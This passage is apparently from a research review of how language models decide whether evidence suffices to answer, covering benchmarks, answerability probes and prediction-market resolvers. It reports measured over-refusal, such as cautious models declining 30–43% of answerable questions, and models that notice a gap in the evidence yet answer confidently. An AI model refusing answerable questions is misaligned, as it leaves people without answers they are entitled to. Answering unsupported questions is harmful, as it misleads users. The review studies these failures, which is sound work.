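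Missing information was the easiest defect for the models to identify in *RefusalBench*. This seems to conflict with NeoQA because the two benchmarks remove different things. A typical *RefusalBench* question asks for a chief executive's name, which the passage no longer gives. That corresponds to NeoQA's missing answer, which models also notice more often than a missing link. The *RefusalBench* result is also partly inflated, because models tended to label defects they couldn't identify as missing information.

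The hardest defect was a mismatch in level of detail, as when a question about the average income in a city comes with a passage that gives two people's salaries. Most of the models tested on NeoQA also did worst on a similar category, its uncertain-specificity questions. In both cases the passage is about the right subject and contains something that looks like an answer, but it doesn't support an answer to the question.

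Other tests show that stronger models still refuse answerable questions and answer questions without enough evidence. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of answering from supplied documents in English and Japanese, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 25.9% of answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was also the model that noticed every contradiction between documents, while many of the others relied on a single source. When the evidence was insufficient, many models gave plausible answers that the documents did not support. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models do well on solvable questions but abstain poorly on underspecified ones, sometimes even after recognising that information is missing.

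Models that search for their own evidence can also fail by finding the reason to abstain and carrying on anyway. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tested this with questions of two to five steps that an agent should decline to answer. In runs where the decisive evidence had already turned up, Kimi K2.6 carried on more than half the time, GLM-5.1 30.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4 least often.

### How recent frontier models divide

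The most recent figures for individual frontier models come from a test that uses satellite data rather than news. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models up to four decades of this data and asked how the land had changed at 56 sites. The models worked as agents, writing code and viewing images, and could answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. That was the right answer to 12 of the 238 questions, because clouds or gaps in the data had left too few clear observations. Each model attempted every question three times.

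The table shows nine of the twelve models. "Recognition questions" ask what is on the ground or what happened there, such as whether a forest was lost or a fire burned. All the recognition questions counted here have an answer, so abstaining on them is over-refusal. The last column covers all 226 questions that have an answer.

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient (of 36 runs) | Abstained on recognition questions | Right in all three runs |
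|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% | 85.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7% | 81.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% | 77.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 33 | 1.4% | 68.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 4.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% | 72.6% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra never missed a case of insufficient evidence, but they over-refused on 30% to 43% of their recognition runs. Gemini 3 Flash never over-refused, but it gave a definite answer in 31 of the 36 runs where it should have abstained. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did well on both counts, so a model can avoid one error without making the other.

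The over-refusals had little to do with the evidence. When the three cautious GPT models abstained on recognition questions, they typically took two or three steps and viewed no images. When they answered the recognition questions that required mapping from images, they were right in 85% to 98% of runs. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. The cautious models abstained in at most 2% of runs on questions they could settle by calculation.

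Only twelve of the questions are unanswerable, and they have hardly any usable evidence, which is the kind of gap that NeoQA's older models handled best. We therefore can't tell from the high scores in the first column whether the models that got them would notice a single missing link among 80 articles.

The models also stated a confidence with every answer, so their abstention can be compared with their calibration. When Claude Opus 5.5 gave a definite answer to a question that had one, its confidence averaged about 70% and it was right about 90% of the time. In the same cases, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 93% confidence and was right about 81% of the time. By this rough measure, Gemini 3 Flash was better calibrated, with a gap of 12 points against 20 for Claude Opus 5.5. But it was by far the worst of the twelve models at recognising insufficient evidence, and Claude Opus 5.5 was among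 the best.

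## How a model judges whether the evidence is enough

The wrong choices in the previous section show which gaps models miss, but not at which step their judgement fails.

### Four steps and how each can fail

Judging whether the evidence is enough involves finding the relevant passages, matching them to each condition in the question, identifying what is missing, and deciding whether to report it. The table applies these steps to the Alveris question about the writer behind #SourcingScandal.

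| Step | Possible failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the passages | With both articles present, the model overlooks the April one, which connects Renek with the hashtag | Over-refusal |
| Match each condition | It attributes the caterer's worry about costs to Renek and picks option 5 | Misreading |
| Notice what is missing | Without the April article, it assumes that Renek is the writer | Over-confident answering |
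| Decide whether to say so | It notes that no article identifies the writer, then picks option 1 as the likeliest answer | Over-confident answering |

These steps sort errors, and a model need not follow them in this order. The last two failures lead to the same choice, so a score like NeoQA's can't show which one occurred. Either could explain why the models tend to answer when only the bridge entity's identity is missing.

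### Labelling evidence as sufficient

Researchers need to know whether the evidence was sufficient before they can tell which step failed. NeoQA's records show this for invented news, but with real documents somebody has to judge it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts documents as sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question. This answer doesn't have to be true, so a running system can apply the definition without being given the right answer.

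The definition doesn't allow a reader to invent connections. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not settle where Bob was born unless the documents add that all her children were born there. The reader can use ordinary background knowledge. "Ali lives in Paris" leaves open whether Ali lives in France or Texas, but a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille settles that it is France. By this standard, the Alveris articles are insufficient without the April one, as they are in NeoQA.

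Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and documents by hand, 63 as sufficient and 52 as insufficient, and tested automatic methods against these labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93.0% of the labels, though with only 115 pairs its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Without the example, it agreed with 87.0%. Gemini's prompt stated the question date and told the model to break the question into smaller ones, including any about hidden assumptions, before deciding. Checking whether the documents contained the known right answer matched 80.9% of the labels.

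The next table shows how five models answered the same 115 questions. The models date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Sufficient: right / abstained / wrong | Insufficient: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
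| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% / 4.8% / 17.5% | 7.7% / 73.1% / 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

Joren and colleagues conclude that large models do well when the evidence is sufficient but often give wrong answers instead of abstaining when it isn't, while small models often fail even with sufficient evidence. The size of this difference depends on the questions. On MuSiQue, the multi-hop collection from the previous section, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 83.4% right with sufficient evidence and Gemma 2 only 23.3%. On the hand-labelled questions, the gap was about 13 points, and Gemma abstained slightly more often than Gemini when the evidence was insufficient.

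Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less once they had documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Abstention should fall when most questions become answerable, and these figures apparently come from FreshQA, where the documents were sufficient for 77.4% of questions. The wrong answers in the table's last column are therefore better evidence of a problem than the drop in abstention, which Joren and colleagues call paradoxical.

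### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Making a system abstain whenever the evidence is insufficient would remove many right answers along with wrong ones. On the larger question sets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient documents. Some of these answers came wholly or partly from the model's memory, and others were correct guesses between two possibilities. Under NeoQA's scoring, such answers would count as over-confident.

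Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals in a logistic regression, a statistical model that they used to predict whether an answer is wrong. One signal is a yes/no label for whether the evidence is sufficient, produced by a smaller model called FLAMe. The other is the answering model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. For open models, they obtained this estimate by generating 20 answers to each question and asking the model repeatedly whether an answer was correct. For commercial models, they asked for a probability directly. The system abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, which the designer can adjust to trade coverage against accuracy.

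On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence raised the accuracy of Gemma's answers by more than 10% at its most cautious settings. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose by more than 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy there, which made its confidence enough to predict most errors.

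The method can also fail on questions like NeoQA's. FLAMe can read only short texts, so the researchers split the documents into chunks and counted the evidence as sufficient if any single chunk was sufficient. If the two Alveris articles fell into different chunks, neither chunk alone would settle the question, and the method would wrongly report insufficient evidence even if FLAMe judged every chunk correctly.

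### What the hidden states contain

A separate line of research looks inside the model. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A readout, or probe, is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. They collect hidden states from questions labelled answerable or unanswerable, usually from around the point where the answer begins, and calculate a score

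*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the hidden state. Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score separates the two groups as well as possible. The language model itself doesn't change.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) applied such readouts to three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. With an ordinary prompt, Google's Flan-UL2 hardly ever abstained on unanswerable MuSiQue questions, and its F1 score for detecting them was 6.8 out of 100. A readout of the same model's last layer, trained on 800 examples, scored 78.3. A readout of the first layer, before the model has related the words to one another, scored only 15.1.

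Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised Flan-UL2's own score from 6.8 to 67.3, while the readout's score stayed at 78.3. The hint seems to have changed mainly whether the model used the information in its hidden states about whether the question was answerable, since that information was about as easy to read without the hint. Across models and datasets, the hint also made answers to answerable questions about 8% worse.

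To test whether the model uses this information, Slobodkin and colleagues altered Flan-UL2's hidden states so that no linear readout could recover whether a question was answerable. On SQuAD 2.0, the model's F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The share of answerable questions it answered exactly right also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the change may have removed other useful information too.

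Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler method. They took the average hidden state for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones:

*v* = mean(*h*, unanswerable) − mean(*h*, answerable)

The result is a direction in the space of hidden states. The researchers calculated one direction for each of many layers and positions, and kept the one that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable" when added during processing. A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along this direction.

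On Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the direction detected a little over 80% of unanswerable questions from the dataset used to find it, slightly fewer than a trained readout did. On other datasets, its detection rate fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for the trained readout. The trained readout transferred better only on MuSiQue. That matters here because MuSiQue's questions, which need several facts, are the closest of the four datasets to NeoQA's.

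Adding the direction strongly enough made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage was insufficient. Unlike a readout alone, this intervention shows that the direction can control abstention, but not that models normally use it to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Lavi and colleagues had chosen the direction for its effect on the word "unanswerable", and a direction that meant only "abstain now", regardless of the evidence, would have produced the same results.

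### Confidence is a different signal

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compares a model's hidden states with the confidence implied by its output. The study tested five open models with up to 14 billion parameters and sorted questions into those the model answered correctly, those it got wrong and those with no answer. Confidence separated the right answers from the rest, but hardly distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. Estimates of answerability read from the hidden states separated the unanswerable questions from the other two groups.

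Wagner measures this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Readouts of hidden states scored 0.97 to 0.99, while readouts of confidence scored 0.54 to 0.67. But a classifier given only the words of the question, without any language model, scored 0.87. The unanswerable questions in that collection are often philosophical, which makes them easy to recognise.

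He therefore repeated the test on a sample of real questions from a Reddit forum, about half of which had a false premise. The word-based classifier fell to 0.59 and the hidden-state readouts to between 0.69 and 0.73, while confidence stayed close to chance. These questions came without articles, so the test does not directly cover missing evidence. But it suggests that a model's confidence in its answer can be a poor guide to whether it should answer, which is another reason not to treat abstention scores as a measure of calibration.

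### How the training examples affect a readout

The examples used to train a readout also affect what it learns, as with the fact-verification classifiers trained on placeholders and near-misses. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two readouts that differed only in their unanswerable examples, which were real passages that don't answer the question for one and blank passages for the other. They then calibrated both on the same real passages to see whether calibration could make up for training on the easier, blank examples.

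It could not. The table shows the results on SQuAD 2.0. The last three columns give the quality of the final answers from 0 to 100, including credit for justified abstentions. In the last two, a readout could replace the model's answer with an abstention.

| Model | AUROC, blank → real passages | No readout | Trained on blanks | Trained on real passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.923 → 0.947 | 81.51 | 78.71 | 82.70 |
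| Gemma 2 9B | 0.904 → 0.934 | 70.65 | 76.92 | 78.85 |

Moving the threshold cannot close that gap, because AUROC depends only on how the readout ranks the questions. The readout trained on blanks made Qwen2.5's final answers worse than using no readout. The better readout did not clearly improve them, since the uncertainty range for the gain includes zero. It let through more answers to unanswerable questions than the readout trained on blanks, but gained more by keeping correct answers. Someone who considers over-confident answers especially harmful might prefer the readout trained on blanks, which is stricter.

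The advantage of real passages disappeared or reversed with some other layers and ways of fitting the readout. The study's other dataset, RepLiQA, had a shortcut: a classifier that saw only the number of words in the question and the passage sorted its questions better than both hidden-state readouts. Similar text-based classifiers were close to chance on SQuAD 2.0, so the results there are better evidence that hidden states contain information about the relation between question and passage.

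Zhang and colleagues say that readouts give "predictive access" to answerability but don't show how the model uses it. An accurate readout therefore doesn't by itself show that a model "knows" a question is unanswerable and answers anyway. A readout is trained on hundreds of labelled examples only to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. It may find a pattern that the model never uses when it writes an answer, or one that only reflects how well the passage's topic matches the question. In the Alveris instance without the April article, the topic matches almost perfectly, so high scores on SQuAD 2.0 don't show that a readout would detect a missing link among 80 articles.

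### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Models that reason step by step before answering provide more direct evidence, because researchers can read what they write. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions covering six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated knowledge, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. They tested 20 models from 2025 or earlier and found that size made almost no difference to how well the models abstained. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion.

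Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average across two pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model with the same starting point. Abstention got worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning improved the answers to answerable questions. Letting the models reason for longer raised accuracy further, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

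*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* measures how often this happens. A language model read the reasoning on underspecified questions, most of them mathematical or medical, and recorded whether it mentioned that something was missing. The study reports how often models detected a gap and how often they abstained. Since nearly every abstention followed a detection, the rates divide the runs into three groups:

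| Model and prompt | Did not notice | Noticed but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, ordinary prompt | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| The same, told to check first | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking, ordinary prompt | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| The same, told to check first | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models often noticed that information was missing and answered anyway, but more often they failed to notice the gap at all. An instruction to check for missing information nearly eliminated the cases where a model noticed a gap and still answered. It helped less with noticing gaps, especially for the DeepSeek model, and it lowered the share of well-specified questions answered correctly by about three percentage points. A model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that determines its answer, so the frequency of each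 failure is only a rough guide to what happens inside the model.

### Does reasoning still make abstention worse?

Most later results agree with AbstentionBench. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The ordinary versions were on average better at abstaining. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. People who took a similar test spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

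*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that switching reasoning on made models slightly less likely to abstain on medical exam questions. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests models on questions about a robot's surroundings, found that reasoning slightly helped the smallest models but hurt those with 8 to 32 billion parameters. A model in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) still often answered unanswerable questions confidently, but gave its answers low confidence when it judged them afterwards.

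The main exception occurs when models are given retrieved documents, which is the setting closest to NeoQA. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so each model could be compared with itself rather than with a differently trained one. Without documents, reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by 14 percentage points. With documents from a single search, it raised the rate by 11.6 points on average for six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 points for the other seven.

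Without documents, reasoning turned 372 abstentions into replies that rejected the question's premise, and turned only 51 such replies into abstentions. Rejecting the premise can be wrong, but it is different from inventing an answer. The general claim that reasoning harms abstention is therefore too broad. The effect differs between model families, as in NeoQA's main experiment, and in a news system it probably also depends on the documents.

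### When a rule overrides the model

In a complete system, a wrong abstention may come from something other than the model's judgement. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checking system. A search component selected up to eight passages, and a model with 9 billion parameters judged the claim. A set of rules then checked the verdict, and the program replaced it with "not enough information" if it failed a check.

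In one part of the study, the system searched only small collections of passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. It found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but it returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled as supported or refuted. The search had found the complete evidence for 33 of those 34. The model itself abstained on 15 of the 33, and the rules overrode its answer on the other 18.

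One of the 18 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours them. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage. Five of the 18 cases followed this pattern. The rule correctly detected a contradiction, but using the verdict from the reasoning would have given the correct answer in all five.

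Another rule checks who said what. A claim about revenue that "goes to states" triggered it by mistake, because "states" can also be a verb of speaking. Over all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and nine were wrong both before and after.

The model's 15 abstentions often reflected a stricter standard than the annotators'. For example, when the evidence described a film as science fiction, the model did not conclude that it wasn't a horror film. That is arguably the better judgement, since a film can be both. On several real-world claims, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model answered that this did not settle whether the event had happened. Whether these abstentions count as over-refusal depends on how much inference the label allows, as with NeoQA's uncertain-specificity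 questions.

Other models showed the same pattern. Ten models judged the same passages, and each answered "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that had a definite label. The original 9-billion-parameter model gave this answer least often, and a version with 122 billion parameters gave it for 28 claims. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check in this part of the study whether the evidence was complete, so some of these abstentions may have been justified.

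### Do irrelevant documents cause over-refusal?

Irrelevant documents could make a model abstain by hiding the evidence it needs. In their second experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections for the FEVER claims with all of Wikipedia, about 21 million passages, but still gave the model at most eight passages. FEVER 2.0 is a later set with deliberately tricky claims. The table shows how many verdicts were correct.

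| Claims | Small collection | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted | 57 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted | 44 of 62 | 45 of 62 |
| FEVER, not enough information | 24 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information | 25 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

The larger collection hardly affected the claims that the evidence settles, so it did not cause much over-refusal. It mostly led the system to give definite verdicts where the correct label was "not enough information". The small collections had contained nothing on the subject of 39 of those 65 claims, which made abstaining easy. With all of Wikipedia, the search could always find something that looked relevant. Some of the new verdicts may be correct, because Wikipedia may contain evidence that the annotators missed.

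Longer inputs had a similar effect in NeoQA, but the published results of NeoQA and the 18-document Cambridge study do not separate over-refusals from misreadings. A direct test would keep the necessary articles, add irrelevant ones and count the two errors separately.

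## Real news: settling forecasts and markets, and chatbots on current events

In NeoQA, the right response to a question that the articles do not settle is always "Unanswerable". This rule is harder to apply to real news, because the answer to many questions is that something did not happen, and newspapers seldom report that. A reader who finds no report of an event has to decide whether it never took place or the articles just don't mention it.

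### Forecasting an event and resolving it

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a certain event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies a forecast of about 60%. Once the time window has closed, somebody has to resolve the question so that the contracts can pay out. Resolution is closer to fact-checking than to forecasting, as Kota (2026) argues in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. It requires evidence about the past rather than well-calibrated probabilities.

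In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had models forecast and later resolve the same 1,499 questions, which models had also written. The questions were about the last months of 2025, such as whether New Zealand would recognise the State of Palestine by the end of the year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro forecast the answers from research done in October and got a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better). Answering 29% every time, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored about 0.207. In January 2026, agents built mostly on the same model looked up what had happened and were right about 95% of the time.

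A forecaster who knows nothing about a question can still give a sensible answer, such as that 29%, but a resolver who knows nothing should abstain. The answer becomes "yes" as soon as the event happens within the window, but "no" normally has to wait until the window closes, unless something makes the event impossible first.

### When silence is evidence

How much a lack of reports shows depends on how likely the articles would have been to report the event. Let *p* be the probability of the event before reading the articles, and *d* the probability that the articles would report it if it had happened. Suppose also that they never report an event that didn't happen. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

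P(event | silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

With *p* = 40% and *d* = 95%, this is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3%. With the same *p* and *d* = 30%, it is 0.28 / 0.88, or about 32%, so the silence has lowered the estimate only a little.

| Chance that the articles would report the event | Chance that it happened, given their silence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 57% | 22% |
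| 30% | 32% |
| 0% | 40% |

Someone who wants to be 95% sure before answering "no" would need articles with at least a 92% chance of reporting the event if it happened. That is hard to reach because a journalist has to report the event and the search has to find the report. If the press covers such an event 95% of the time and the search finds the coverage 60% of the time, *d* is only 57%.

Articles published before the window opened can't report the event, however many there are (the last row of the table). Some reports may still be missing the day after the window closes, so finding no report a week later is stronger evidence that the event didn't happen. Later articles spoil a forecasting test, but they are often the best evidence for settling the question.

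Bosse and colleagues contrast an easy question with a hard one. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would have heard, so the lack of reports settles the question. It is harder to tell whether the US Treasury's sanctions office added at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under two particular orders, because such additions may get little coverage. The reliable way to check is to search the office's own database. The Gemini agents got this question wrong. It is equally hard to tell whether the EU or Italy published a tender for an extension of a submarine cable to East Africa, because no newspaper would have reported that they hadn't.

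A resolver can also be right largely independently of the articles. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved to "no", because such institutions are slow. If an event has a prior probability of 5%, and the articles would report it only 30% of the time if it happened, finding no report lowers the probability to 3.6%. The resolver can then safely answer "no", but could have done so almost as safely without reading the articles.

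NeoQA's strict rule is poorly suited to resolving questions as "no". The agents resolved 1,058 of the 1,499 questions that way. Some of those answers rest on an explicit report, such as one of a failed vote, but a resolver that always required such a report would wrongly abstain on many of the others. A better rule would allow "no" only if the articles would very probably have reported the event had it happened.

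### Models that have to say yes or no

Kota's experiment gave three models no way to abstain. It used 1,189 yes/no questions from 703 Kalshi markets that closed in or after May 2025. For each question, a search engine fetched up to ten sources published no later than one day after the market's resolution date. All three models received the same sources, and each returned "yes" or "no" with a confidence between 0 and 1. Their instructions were to use their best judgement if the evidence was ambiguous. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in its methods and GPT-4o in its results.

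Each model alone got between 81% and 82.5% of the questions right, and a majority vote got 82.9%. Always answering "no" would have got 59%.

Some of the errors came from treating a lack of reports as evidence when it was not. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly reasoned that a forecast does not show that the index rose that high, and then all three answered "no". Sources that old could not have reported the rise, so the lack of a report should not have changed the probability. A model that has to answer anyway is making a forecast and should choose whichever outcome seems more likely, but these three defaulted to "no".

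Another question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in season 51 of *Saturday Night Live*, an American comedy show. The search returned ten sources that named confirmed hosts but not Powell, and all three models again wrongly answered "no". According to Kota, the articles either predated the announcement or left Powell out. Ten lists that all stop at the same point in the season are hardly better evidence than one. Still, this mistake is easier to understand, because a complete list of hosts would have settled the question and ten lists look like strong evidence.

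In a third case, the sources contained most of the evidence. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources put the cuts in the House of Representatives' bill at about $625 billion and suggested that the Senate's version would add more than $200 billion. The models worked out that this would pass the threshold, but they answered "no" because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. The right answer was "yes". This resembles a NeoQA question with a missing link, except that the models identified the gap. Abstaining would have been the natural choice, but the models could only answer "yes" or "no", so "no" had to cover both "this did not happen" and "these sources don't show that it happened".

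Kota then looked for signs of how reliable a verdict was. The most useful sign was whether the models agreed, and where they did, their average confidence also helped. The table splits the questions on which all three models agreed into two groups, using a cutoff of 0.91 for average confidence, the median for the whole set.

| Verdicts | Questions | Majority right | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree, higher confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
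| All three agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% | 89 |

When all three models agreed, they were right 88.3% of the time overall. When they split, the majority was right little more than half the time, and confidence made almost no difference. Kota proposes automatically settling only the questions on which the models agree with high confidence, which would cover 47% of the set, and sending the rest to people.

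Checking only for disagreement would miss 114 of the 203 errors, because the models were unanimous on them. The models tend to fail on the same questions, as one would expect when they all read the same ten sources. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The confidence scores catch most of these shared errors, but many correct answers would also be sent for review. Of the 626 questions that would go to a person, the majority had answered 435 correctly, which is 44% of all its correct answers.

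We cannot tell whether withholding those 435 answers would be over-refusal, because Kota did not label which sets of sources were sufficient. Some of the answers were probably well supported, but others may have been right only because "no" is right more often than not. The study therefore shows how well agreement and confidence predict a correct verdict, not whether the models can recognise sufficient evidence. The exact percentages may also change on new questions, because Kota set the cutoff on the same data and many questions come from the same market.

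Accuracy varied widely by subject, from 93% for sports and finance to 66% for cryptocurrency and 58% for questions about companies. Kota also cites a test by Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchain programs, in which an AI resolver got 99.7% of sports questions right but only 84.3% of political ones. This may be partly because some events are more likely to be reported than others. Every match has a published result, so a search that finds the right page will settle the question either way, while much of what companies do or don't do goes unreported.

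In a further experiment, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. Accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota concludes that confident but mistaken models lead the others to abandon correct answers, but the paper's own figures don't support this. Only 88 answers changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, and a net loss of two answers cannot account for a fall of nearly seven percentage points. Before the discussion, the models in this run were right on only 80.2% of the questions where they agreed, compared with 88.3% in the original run, so something else must have differed between the runs.

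For future work, Kota suggests adding abstention as a third output, partly because some unanimous errors would become a mix of votes and abstentions that a person could check. The S&P 500 and Medicaid cases support this, since the gap appeared in the models' own reasoning. Abstention would probably help less in the Glen Powell case, where nothing in the sources looked incomplete.

### Systems that can withhold a verdict

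Some automatic resolvers do have a third output. It can cover several situations that call for different next steps:

| Situation | Suitable response | What could settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| The window is open and the event has not happened | "Too early", perhaps with a forecast | Waiting |
| The window has closed, and the articles would almost certainly have reported the event | "No" | It is already settled |
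| The window has closed, but the articles could easily have missed the event | Abstain | A better search or later articles |
| The question is ambiguous, or its official source never published the data | Annul the question | Nothing, unless somebody rules on what the question means |

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published rule for abstaining. The benchmark tests whether models can think of smaller questions whose answers would change people's forecasts on a larger one. For example, one larger question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, and a smaller one was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. Eight models each wrote 293 smaller questions, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched news articles for the answers.

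The resolver returns "resolvable=false" if any of the following applies:

- the event or data is missing or unreported
- the criteria are ambiguous or contradictory
- the evidence is indirect, or doesn't match the criteria exactly
- the sources conflict and the conflict cannot be resolved
- no reliable time for the event can be established
- anything else prevents a definite answer

Under the instructions, the model must not guess or infer, and must choose "resolvable=false" if any doubt remains. For "yes", this works much like NeoQA's rule. For "no", two of the instructions can conflict. Every verdict requires explicit evidence, but the answer is also "no" if the condition was never met before the window closed. Often the only evidence that it was never met is that no article reports it, so the resolver has to judge whether the news would have reported the event.

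It gave no verdict on 192 of the 2,344 questions, or about 8%. Dai and colleagues examined 50 of these. Half depended on data that was unavailable or not detailed enough, such as daily revenue figures that appear on a live dashboard but not in news archives. In 18%, the event or the data fell outside the window. The other 32% concerned things that are hard to observe, including negatives that nobody can verify. One question was whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *TIME* magazine in a certain period. Answering "no" requires checking every cover from that period.

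People checked about 20 questions for each of the eight models and found the resolver's outcomes right in 96.9% of cases. This supports the verdicts the resolver gives, but the study doesn't report how many of the 192 withheld verdicts a more persistent search could have settled. That number would also depend on what counts as available evidence. Abstaining on the daily revenue question is correct for a resolver limited to news articles, but it would be over-refusal for one that could read the dashboard.

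Bosse and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their system used three Gemini 3 Pro agents and added Claude Opus 4.5 as a fourth if the three disagreed. It annulled five of the 1,499 questions, and would have annulled none without Opus. An expert then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found three that should have been annulled. The system had annulled only one of them. From this sample, the researchers estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, with a plausible range from 1.1% to 8.4%. Even the bottom of that range would mean about 16 questions, roughly three times as many as the system annulled.

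The prompt may have contributed, because its published version has the model answer "yes" or "no" and put any doubt about whether the question can be settled in a separate field for weaknesses in the argument. The choice of model also mattered. One question was whether a US government website would list any new road-safety grants between mid-October and the end of December. Gemini checked the site in January, found a "last updated" date inside the window and gave a verdict. Depending on its prompt, Opus either determined that the current page couldn't settle the question or found archived copies of it from the right months.

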